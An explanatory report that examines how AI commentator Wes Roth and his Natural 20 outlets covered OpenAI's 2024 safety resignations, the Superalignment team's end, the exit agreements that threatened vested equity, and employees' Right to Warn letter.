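# Wes Roth's Coverage of OpenAI's Safety Departures and Safety Controversies

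## Who is Wes Roth, and how does his channel report AI news?

Wes Roth is a commentator on artificial intelligence. He runs a YouTube channel under his own name, publishes the newsletter Natural 20 and co-hosts an interview podcast with Dylan Curious. He regularly covers OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In May and June 2024, during a series of public disputes over safety at OpenAI, senior researchers resigned and former employees accused the company of silencing its critics. Roth's AI news had an audience of a few hundred thousand at the time.

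### OpenAI before and during the disputes

Three terms come up often in these disputes. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to learn how to steer superintelligent AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported at the time that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power.

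Four months later the company nearly came apart. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the ground that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, an explanation that Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune the next day, found somewhat cryptic. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on that board and voted for the removal. Staff threatened to quit, Altman came back within days, and most of the old board left, a sequence that the technology newsletter Platformer retold in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

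Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, left the same week and wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). The journalist Kelsey Piper then reported that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign exit papers (quoted in Willison, 2024). In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

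### The channel, the newsletter and the podcast

Roth came to AI from small business. According to the biography on his company's website, he is an immigrant and entrepreneur who started his first business at age eight, and his subjects are small business, AI, marketing and building wealth. The biography lists no background in AI research or journalism. The company, Natural 20, is based in California, and its remote staff mostly live in one part of San Diego. Its stated purpose is to help people learn and use AI in their personal and business lives.

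In mid-May 2024, the newsletter claimed more than 250,000 subscribers across itself and the YouTube channel combined. The marketing agency ATAK Interactive's *17 AI YouTubers We're Actually Watching Right Now, 2026* (2026) gives more than 293,000 for the channel alone. The two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, since the first adds two lists together and may count the same person twice. Roth is well established in this field but not among its largest names. The agency's list credits Matt Wolfe, who reviews AI tools, with over 800,000 subscribers, and AI Explained, a channel that works through research papers, with over 400,000.

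Roth also hosts a newer podcast with Dylan Curious. In *AI Pod by Wes Roth and Dylan Curious*, Roth and Curious (2025) promise interviews with "top experts, researchers, and builders" and say they are not afraid to go off-script. By May 2026 they had released 39 episodes, with guests from well beyond the AI labs. In a July 2025 episode, two technology-industry veterans, Joe Ternasky and Jordan Thibodeau, discuss acquisitions, antitrust, engineering careers and OpenAI's deal-making. Dylan Curious Newsletter's *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast* advertises another episode from that month about Tesla's robotaxis.

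Natural 20 also sells training and advertising space. The mid-May 2024 issue ends with a letter inviting readers to join "Natural 20 AI University", a paid community offering daily tutorials by Roth, lessons on building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and a network of early adopters. By 2026, the main menu of the newsletter's website linked to an "AI Mastery Course", beside a slogan about raising productivity and profits. A later issue, *Ilya Sutskever Warns of AI Explosion*, opens with an advertisement for the news digest 1440.

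This business gives Roth a reason to keep people interested in AI, and it more clearly encourages him to dramatize the news than to take OpenAI's side. A story about a reckless company can hold an audience as well as a story about a brilliant one, and either story can make AI seem powerful, which helps someone who sells lessons in using it.

### How he puts a video together

Roth usually opens his video descriptions with the same few lines, in which he offers the latest AI news, names OpenAI first among the companies he covers, and invites viewers to "get ready for the rollout of AGI". He then links to his channel, X account and newsletter, and on some videos he also lists sources. Even a video about Chinese models has the OpenAI hashtag.

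That video, *Deepseek R2 and Wan 2.1* (Roth, 2025), is a fairly typical example of the news format. Posted on 2 March 2025, it runs for just under eleven minutes and covers models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The description links to a Reuters report from the previous week, a post on X by an account called Kabooki AI, and another YouTube video. It is unclear from the links alone how much of the video Roth spent reading those sources aloud and how much he spent on his own commentary.

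The best outside description of that balance comes from ATAK Interactive, whose reviewer finds Roth fast and opinionated and says he stands out for his editorial perspective, since he tells viewers what an event means as well as what happened. The review is a recommendation from an agency that sells AI services to businesses, and it cites no particular video. Still, it suggests that Roth does more than read out the news, so a full account of his coverage would need to examine his spoken commentary as well as his choice of sources.

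At other times he simply posts someone else's speech. One example is his upload of Sutskever's talk at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, in December 2024. Roth's own contribution to that video is mostly the packaging.

The newsletter also comes in two formats. Natural 20's *Archive* has twelve items under Roth's byline between 7 and 17 April 2026. Five are roundups, which lead with one story and list several more after the word "PLUS". The other seven each cover a single subject, and one is a 25-minute read. The format matters for a contested story because a roundup allows perhaps a paragraph for each item. That is enough to report a resignation but hardly enough to set out what the person leaving said, what the company replied and which of them had the better evidence.

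### Titles and what lies beneath them

Readers can compare the title of Roth's Sutskever upload directly with part of the talk, which is available in transcript. The title puts the words "Superintelligence is Self Aware, Unpredictable and Highly Agentic" in quotation marks after Sutskever's name. An agentic system pursues goals through its own actions, rather than only answering questions.

CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence* transcribes a passage that begins 14 minutes and 47 seconds into the video. Sutskever first says that superintelligence will differ in kind from present AI. He finds the language models of the day strangely unreliable and easily confused even though they score far above people on tests, and he admits that it is unclear how to reconcile those two facts. He then predicts that "sooner or later" such systems "are actually going to be agentic in a real way".

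"Highly agentic" is a reasonable summary of that. But the title turns an undated forecast into a present-tense statement about superintelligence, and it omits Sutskever's puzzlement about current models. It also puts quotation marks around a sentence that isn't in the passage and reads more like a summary of several points than like speech. The passage doesn't show whether Sutskever used the words "self aware" and "unpredictable" elsewhere in the talk. Overall, the distortion looks mild, because few viewers would have concluded that superintelligence already existed, and anyone who played the video could hear Sutskever for themselves.

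Other titles match their sources less closely. Lifeboat Foundation's *Researchers STUNNED As AI Improves ITSELF Towards Superintelligence “OpenAI have ‘broken out’…* (2025) preserves the title and description of a video Roth posted in January 2025. The title refers to "researchers", but the description lists only one source, a link to a post on the discussion forum LessWrong labelled "Gwern", the pen name of an independent writer on AI. Roth may have included more people in the video itself, but he listed none of them in the description.

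The title of the March 2025 video lists DeepSeek's R2 model first and includes the claim that open-source AI "DESTROYS *everyone*". The Reuters headline in the description is about DeepSeek rushing to launch a new model, so the model had not yet come out. The source supports a story about haste and competition, but not a claim that R2 had beaten anyone.

All three titles are more certain or more dramatic than the material under them, but each time Roth leaves the viewer a way to find that out, through what is said in the video or through a link. The habit does not favour either side of the argument over AI safety, since it could make a company's product sound unbeatable or a critic's warning sound like a proven fact. Roth's titles are therefore poor evidence of what he thinks, or even of what he says in the videos.

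### What he has said about risk

Roth's plainest statement on the subject is about OpenAI's rival Anthropic and came two years after the events at OpenAI. On 12 April 2026, he published an article about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and its system card, the document in which a lab reports how it tested a model and what it found. In the summary line under his byline, he writes that the card contains "some of the most alarming safety findings any lab has ever published". This strong judgement rests on the lab's own disclosures, but the line was also written to get people to open the article, so it deserves less weight than a considered argument would.

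Half of the twelve pieces from that fortnight mention Mythos in the headline or summary line, including one reporting that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. In February of the same year, Natural 20 had published Roth's piece "The Scariest Chart in AI", about the evaluation group METR's measurements of how quickly AI agents were improving. By 2026, Roth was giving safety findings prominent space.

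The standing descriptions of his work are more optimistic. "Get ready for the rollout of AGI" presents AGI as a product on its way to customers, and the podcast's blurb mentions superintelligence alongside autonomous cars and startups. This promotional copy would suit someone who thinks AI is both very useful and rather frightening about as well as it would suit a pure enthusiast. None of it takes a position on whether OpenAI was handling the risks responsibly in 2024.

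### What remains of his 2024 coverage

Searches by event, in the newsletter and on transcript sites found one item from Roth's outlets on the OpenAI controversies in May and June 2024. It is *Ilya Sutskever Exits OpenAI*, a written roundup from Natural 20 in mid-May, which is available in full. The searches found no transcript of any video by Roth on the resignations, the exit agreements or the employees' letter, and they did not cover July through September, so he may well have said a good deal about all three.

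It is unclear whether Roth wrote even the one surviving item, because the issue has no byline. Natural 20 listed both Roth and Oliver Buchannon as authors in June 2026. That does not show who was writing two years earlier, but it is reason enough to attribute unsigned text to the newsletter and not treat it as Roth's personal opinion.

The later material features the same people but does not return to the dispute. In the transcribed part of the NeurIPS talk, Sutskever discusses what future systems will be like and does not mention his former employer. The January 2025 video is about OpenAI's technical progress. The podcast began in 2025, too late to record Roth's reactions as the resignations happened.

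## How did he cover the departures of Sutskever and Leike and the end of the Superalignment team?

No transcript of Roth's 2024 videos was available, so it is unclear which explanation of the two exits he favoured, how sure of it he was, or what he thought of the safety staff who left later. Any video he made that week would have to be judged by what was public when he recorded it. On 15 May 2024, a commentator would have known of two resignations and had almost nothing to explain them. By the evening of 18 May, there was also a detailed public complaint, news that the team no longer existed, and a reply from the company.

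### From 14 to 18 May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", which, taken at face value, is an endorsement from the person best placed to give one. Altman called him a dear friend and one of the greatest minds of their generation. *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the research director, would become chief scientist, and that Sutskever was moving to a project he did not yet name.

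Leike's full announcement was "I resigned." Fortune dates the post to Tuesday, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to 15 May. He gave no reason for another two days. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running timeline, noted that the reasons were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI".

A commentator could still have noticed a pattern that early. On 15 May Fortune questioned whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually being hollowed out, and pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher the company had reportedly fired for leaking. But anyone who told viewers before that Friday that Leike had quit over safety was guessing, though correctly.

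On Friday 17 May, Leike posted a thread on X explaining his resignation. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes the thread's central charge, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike said his disagreements with the leadership over core priorities had reached a breaking point, and that much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models. He still thought the company could be fixed, and ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving to act with the gravity their work called for and saying he was counting on them to change the culture.

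The same day, Bloomberg and Wired reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into broader research. John Schulman, a co-founder whose team fine-tuned models after their initial training, was to take over the team's responsibilities. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* places Leike's thread after Wired's report, while Popular Science describes the two as appearing alongside each other. If The Verge is right, OpenAI did not break up the team to punish Leike for the thread, and a video implying that it did would have had the order wrong.

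Altman replied quickly and conceded a good deal. He wrote "he's right we have a lot more to do", said the company was committed to doing it, and promised a longer post, according to a copy of a Gizmodo report on the site Gizmode. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published that post on 18 May. The Decoder, a technology news site, called it "lengthy but ultimately vague" and said its message was that the path to AGI is uncertain and that OpenAI would keep advocating for safety. If that summary is right, the two executives defended their general intentions but left Leike's complaint about priorities largely unanswered.

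### The promise of computing power

Numbers can, in principle, settle part of the dispute. When OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, it wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It gave the team four years to work out how to control such systems. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.

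OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though people often repeat the pledge as a fifth of all its computing power. If OpenAI had doubled its supply by the following summer, the promised amount would have been a tenth of the new total. It is also unclear how the company planned to provide the computing over the four years. It may have meant to reserve a fifth of those machines for the team throughout, or to hand over a fixed quantity of computing by 2027. In the second case, it could have delivered very little during the roughly ten months the team existed without formally breaking its word.

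The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, relaying a TechCrunch article, states that the team never received the computing power it was promised and that the shortage kept it from doing its job properly. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the team, also said in an interview after leaving that OpenAI had broken the commitment, and that it had been a key part of recruiting people.

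Neither account says how much computing power the team received, and The Blaze describes the pledge more loosely, as a share of the company's total resources. The claim that the team was short of computing power is therefore well supported, but the exact size of the shortfall is not. A careful commentator would have distinguished the shortage from its size, and one speaking on 17 May would have had little evidence besides Leike's own statements.

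### Why did they leave?

At least three explanations fit the departures: OpenAI was neglecting safety, Sutskever's position had become impossible after the failed removal of Altman, or the team had lost a dispute over computing power. These explanations overlap, and some fit one man better than the other.

Leike gave neglect of safety as his reason for leaving. He had led the safety work and could see how the company treated it, although he was also a party to the dispute and would naturally rate his own field's needs highly. Fortune reported on 23 May that hundreds of people had joined since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had tended to come from AI research or the safety community. This makes his account easier to believe without assuming bad faith, because hiring alone can move a company away from its older priorities.

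The Decoder raised a more charitable possibility, that OpenAI had overestimated the risk of AGI. If so, the company moved resources away from a problem that looked less urgent than it had in 2023. This explanation is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's reply to Leike. An executive who thought the danger was exaggerated would not normally agree in public that there was a lot more to do.

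In the blog post *OpenAI: Exodus*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Leike's thread as saying that OpenAI had starved the team of resources and broken its public commitments. If that is right, the team's shortage of computing power was itself a form of neglect. The pledge was supposed to protect the team from having to compete for processors, which counts against the more innocent explanation that processors were scarce and every research group got less than it wanted.

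The failed removal of Altman explains Sutskever's exit much better than Leike's. Sutskever soon said he regretted his part in the firing, and he did not return to the board. When Altman came back as chief executive, he wrote, in a line Metz quotes, that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". According to Semafor, Sutskever had reportedly not been seen in the office since then, and Pachocki had reportedly taken over his responsibilities well before getting the title of chief scientist. By May, Sutskever seems to have held that role mostly in name. Leike had not sat on the board, but the episode may still have hurt his team, since it sidelined one of its two leaders, and Aschenbrenner described personnel changes and some "reprioritization" after November.

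Later reporting ties Altman's removal more closely to safety than most people could have known at the time. Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, describe about seventy pages of messages, personnel documents and commentary that Sutskever compiled in the autumn of 2023 and secretly sent to fellow board members. In them he alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board, and had deceived them about internal safety protocols. These are the allegations of one man who was trying to remove Altman, but they make his farewell hard to take literally. Six months before he professed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AGI, he had told a board member that Altman was not the person who should have "his finger on the button". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been polite when he left, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements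 discouraged criticism.

The most defensible reading is therefore that Leike left mainly over safety priorities, with computing power as a specific grievance, while Sutskever left mainly because he had lost a struggle with Altman that was partly about safety. Any May 2024 video that gave a single reason for both departures went beyond the evidence. It would be unfair to fault Roth, or anyone else, for not knowing about the memos.

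### How another YouTuber handled it

Matthew Berman, who also runs an AI news channel, made a video about the same events. It covers Leike's thread, so he recorded it on or after 17 May. Video Highlight's *Major Leadership DRAMA at OpenAI* is a flawed machine-made summary of the video. It gives Sutskever's name as "Ilia Suk", for example, so it is more reliable for Berman's topics than for his wording.

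Berman begins with the GPT-4o launch and Sutskever's absence, goes back to Altman's firing, and then turns to the resignations. He speculates about what Sutskever had been working on during his long silence. He appears to draw on all three explanations, mentioning the earlier tension between Altman and Sutskever, Leike's objections to the company's priorities, and the team's struggle for resources. He adds his own point that OpenAI had plenty of processors available through Microsoft, which makes the team's shortage look like a choice by management. That is a fair argument, but access to a large supply doesn't show how much of it was free.

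He also notes the corporate tone of some of the statements and treats it as a sign that OpenAI had moved away from its original ethos. This is weaker evidence, because departing executives and their employers often write that way.

Berman gives OpenAI's side less coverage. His summary includes Altman's thanks to Sutskever but neither of the replies to Leike, perhaps because he recorded too early to include the second. The phrase "They Don't Care About Safety," which appears in quotation marks in his title, is harsher than Leike's charge that safety had taken a back seat.

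Berman's video gives some idea of the choices a commentator had that week, but not of how Roth made them. The choices were how far back to begin the story, whether to treat the departing employees' account as settled, and whether to wait a day for OpenAI's response.

### The departures that followed

Safety staff kept leaving, which somewhat strengthened Leike's case. Schulman, who had inherited the Superalignment team's work, left for Anthropic in August. Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The figure should stay attributed to him because he was a critic who had already quit, and the total depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. It also doesn't separate resignations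 on principle from dismissals or moves to better jobs.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness, left in October, and Rosie Campbell followed late in the year. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* found that people in this wave often cited changes in company culture and a lack of investment in safety. Their reasons are more useful than the number of departures because several people gave reasons close to Leike's, though they had worked together and may have influenced one another.

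Safety staff continued to leave OpenAI. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, a Gizmodo writer compared leading safety at the company to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. The accompanying list of departures covers "safety" in a loose sense, including a researcher who worked on mental health alongside people who worried about superintelligence. Those departures may have had little to do with the quarrel of May 2024.

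## How did he cover the exit agreements and the letters from former employees?

As with the resignations, no video by Roth on the exit agreements or the employees' letters was available. Searches also found nothing by him on more recent disputes of the same kind, though he may have covered those too. The date of any video on the exit agreements would matter a great deal because the public evidence kept changing in the week after 17 May 2024. Altman's explanation looked considerably better on the first weekend than it did by the following Thursday.

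### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, first reported on the exit agreements in Vox on Friday 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticism. She had seen the agreement and gave it as the reason so few former employees would talk about OpenAI.

The pressure on departing employees came from their equity, a share in the company that they earned in stages. Like staff at many start-ups, they often expected it to make up most of their earnings. Once a portion had vested, they generally thought of it as theirs, like last month's salary. But according to a Vox passage that the blogger Hasnain reproduces, a letter in OpenAI's termination documents told them they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units.

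A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue a former employer over past events, but OpenAI's agreement went much further. In the passage Willison quotes, Piper writes that it forbade people to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which she thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

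Some companies buy silence from departing employees, usually with severance they would not otherwise get. OpenAI instead threatened employees with the loss of pay they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called such a threat "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider repeated.

The ban on mentioning the agreement mattered as much as the ban on criticism, because outsiders couldn't tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who was afraid to voice them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after Piper's report, argues that the secrecy also kept many current employees from realising what was going on. A careful commentator would therefore not have treated silence or good wishes from people leaving OpenAI as evidence that they were content. Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, left without signing,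 which is one reason he could speak freely afterwards.

### Altman's reply and the signed documents

Altman responded on X on Saturday 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and apologised for it. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he had not known about the provision. Vox added a note about his statement to Piper's article that evening.

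A YouTuber recording that weekend had a detailed report and Altman's partial denial to work from. It was fair to report the denial and to believe it provisionally. But Altman had confirmed the report's most important fact, that the clause existed. He said that nobody had lost equity, which didn't address the complaint that the threat of losing it kept people quiet. A former employee with millions of dollars at stake had good reason to say nothing, whether or not OpenAI had ever carried out the threat.

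On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published a second report by Piper, this time with company documents. One of them, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reports that Altman had signed it, and that by Piper's reading it gave the company sweeping power over that equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the former head of personnel, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Gizmodo adds that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the non-disparagement agreement.

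These signatures don't prove that Altman lied. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and a holding company's papers are further from daily practice than a letter sent to departing employees. His statement "i did not know this was happening" is also vague enough to mean that he didn't know how the company was using the clause. But the document determined who controlled his employees' main form of pay. The most charitable remaining reading is that he signed it without taking in what it said.

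The evidence is more damaging to Kwon. In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and took the blame for the delay. But the letter he had signed states the condition in plain language, so it is hard to see how it could have gone unnoticed until then.

A video published on 19 May could reasonably have repeated Altman's denial. But if its maker never returned to the subject after 22 May, viewers were left with an explanation that OpenAI's own documents had badly weakened.

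### Who was still bound?

On Thursday 23 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most of its former employees from the non-disparagement terms. The company told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that OpenAI was removing such clauses from its exit paperwork.

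This was a substantial concession, but critics questioned how far it reached. It applied only to one-way agreements. Agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee stayed in force, and some observers suspected that senior people who had negotiated their own exits had signed such agreements. It was also uncertain whether every former employee had received the memo.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposes that former OpenAI employees declare whether they are free to criticise the company. This resembles a practice of some websites, which posted a notice that they had never received a secret demand for customer data. They could take the notice down if a demand arrived, which told the public what the law stopped them from saying. The post puts the number of people OpenAI had silenced in the hundreds and lists seven who had said they were not bound by a non-disparagement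 agreement.

The gap between those numbers is only weak evidence that OpenAI was still holding people to the terms, because most people who leave a company never write about it in public. Even people OpenAI had released from the ban on criticism could stay silent. One former employee said that after their release they still thought they were forbidden to mention that the ban had existed, and had asked human resources for permission before saying anything.

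It was also doubtful that OpenAI could have enforced the terms. Some readers of the documents argued that the equity papers required only a "general release" without specifying its contents. If so, an employee might have been entitled to sign an ordinary promise not to sue and keep the shares. Others pointed out that OpenAI had presented the equity as pay, so cancelling it over an undisclosed condition might itself have been a breach of contract. These arguments are plausible, but an employee who tested them would have risked losing the shares and facing a legal fight with a company then valued at about $80 billion. Anyone who had already signed was in an even weaker position.

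In July the dispute turned to whistleblowing law. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and a letter dated 1 July urged its chair to act. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes the relevant rules, which bar agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. This allegation was more serious than unfair treatment of departing employees because it concerned what employees could tell the government. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* includes her reply,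 but its headline gives only the accusation.

### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known of the employees' letters, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from non-disparagement obligations. According to VentureBeat, its 13 signatories were eleven current or former OpenAI employees, one current Google DeepMind employee who had previously worked at Anthropic, and one former DeepMind researcher. Schwaiger reports in *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* that all the signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names. Their anonymity is understandable given the subject, but it meant the public could judge the experience of only the signatories who were named.

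The letter argues that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower law is not enough, in the signatories' view, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they had in mind were not yet regulated. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, attached it to his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September. It asks AI companies to:

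1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using vested pay to punish such criticism;
2. create an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
3. support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
4. refrain from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

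OpenAI had already conceded much of what the letter asked about non-disparagement. The request about confidential information was far more controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let staff disclose secrets as they saw fit. An AI company can't easily discuss an unreleased model or a weakness in its security if anyone present may later decide that the public ought to know. Colleagues might respond by excluding safety researchers from sensitive meetings, and the researchers would then know less about the risks they were supposed to catch.

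The letter partly addresses Achiam's objection. It accepts that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, it says they should be free to take their concerns to the public. The objection still has some force, because the letter leaves individual employees to judge whether a company's process is adequate and whether it has failed. But a company could greatly reduce the problem by setting up a channel that its staff trusted.

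Aschenbrenner's dismissal that spring shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as a secret. By his own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI evidently disagreed. Even with a rule that protects responsible disclosure, someone other than the employee and the employer has to decide such cases, and the independent body the letter requested might have done that.

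OpenAI's reply was conciliatory and general. The company agreed that rigorous debate was important, defended its safety record, and pointed to an anonymous hotline that staff could already use. A company-run hotline is much less than the letter had asked for, because complaints made through it don't go to regulators or outside experts. A commentator who read out the letter's four requests and then this reply would have given viewers most of what they needed to see where the two sides differed.

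Platformer made a different criticism of the letter, that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. This is fair, because the letter is evidence that some insiders were worried, but not that OpenAI had taken any particular risk. Confidentiality agreements explain part of the vagueness, because the release in May allowed people to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets. In July, The Washington Post reported a more specific concern among employees, that OpenAI had failed to follow its own security testing protocol to meet the May launch date for its latest model.

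### Later letters

Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote again in August, to California state senator Scott Wiener. His bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, and OpenAI opposed it. Fortune (2024) quotes them as saying that the company's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". This claim about motives is harder to support than a claim about contracts. OpenAI's opposition looked inconsistent because it had called for regulation in general, but a company can want national rules and sincerely dislike a state law. Critics with no connection to OpenAI also thought the bill would stifle innovation and punish model developers when the concern should be how people used AI.

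Saunders told the Senate in September that he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He asked for outside testing before and after companies deploy their models, and for an independent oversight organisation. His argument would apply to any company with a commercial interest in judging its own product safe, whereas the argument in the letter to Wiener depends on OpenAI acting in bad faith.

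In April 2025, former employees' criticism shifted to OpenAI's plan to give its for-profit business more independence from the non-profit that controlled it. Twelve of them asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, accusing it of betraying the mission that had attracted them. Less than two weeks later, Fortune reported, several of the twelve signed an open letter against the plan. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton signed both this letter and Right to Warn, so a video that presented each letter's signatories as a new group of insiders would have exaggerated the number of critics.

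LawAI, a legal research group, says the controversy over the exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed their own whistleblower law, and that it partly led to a later federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.
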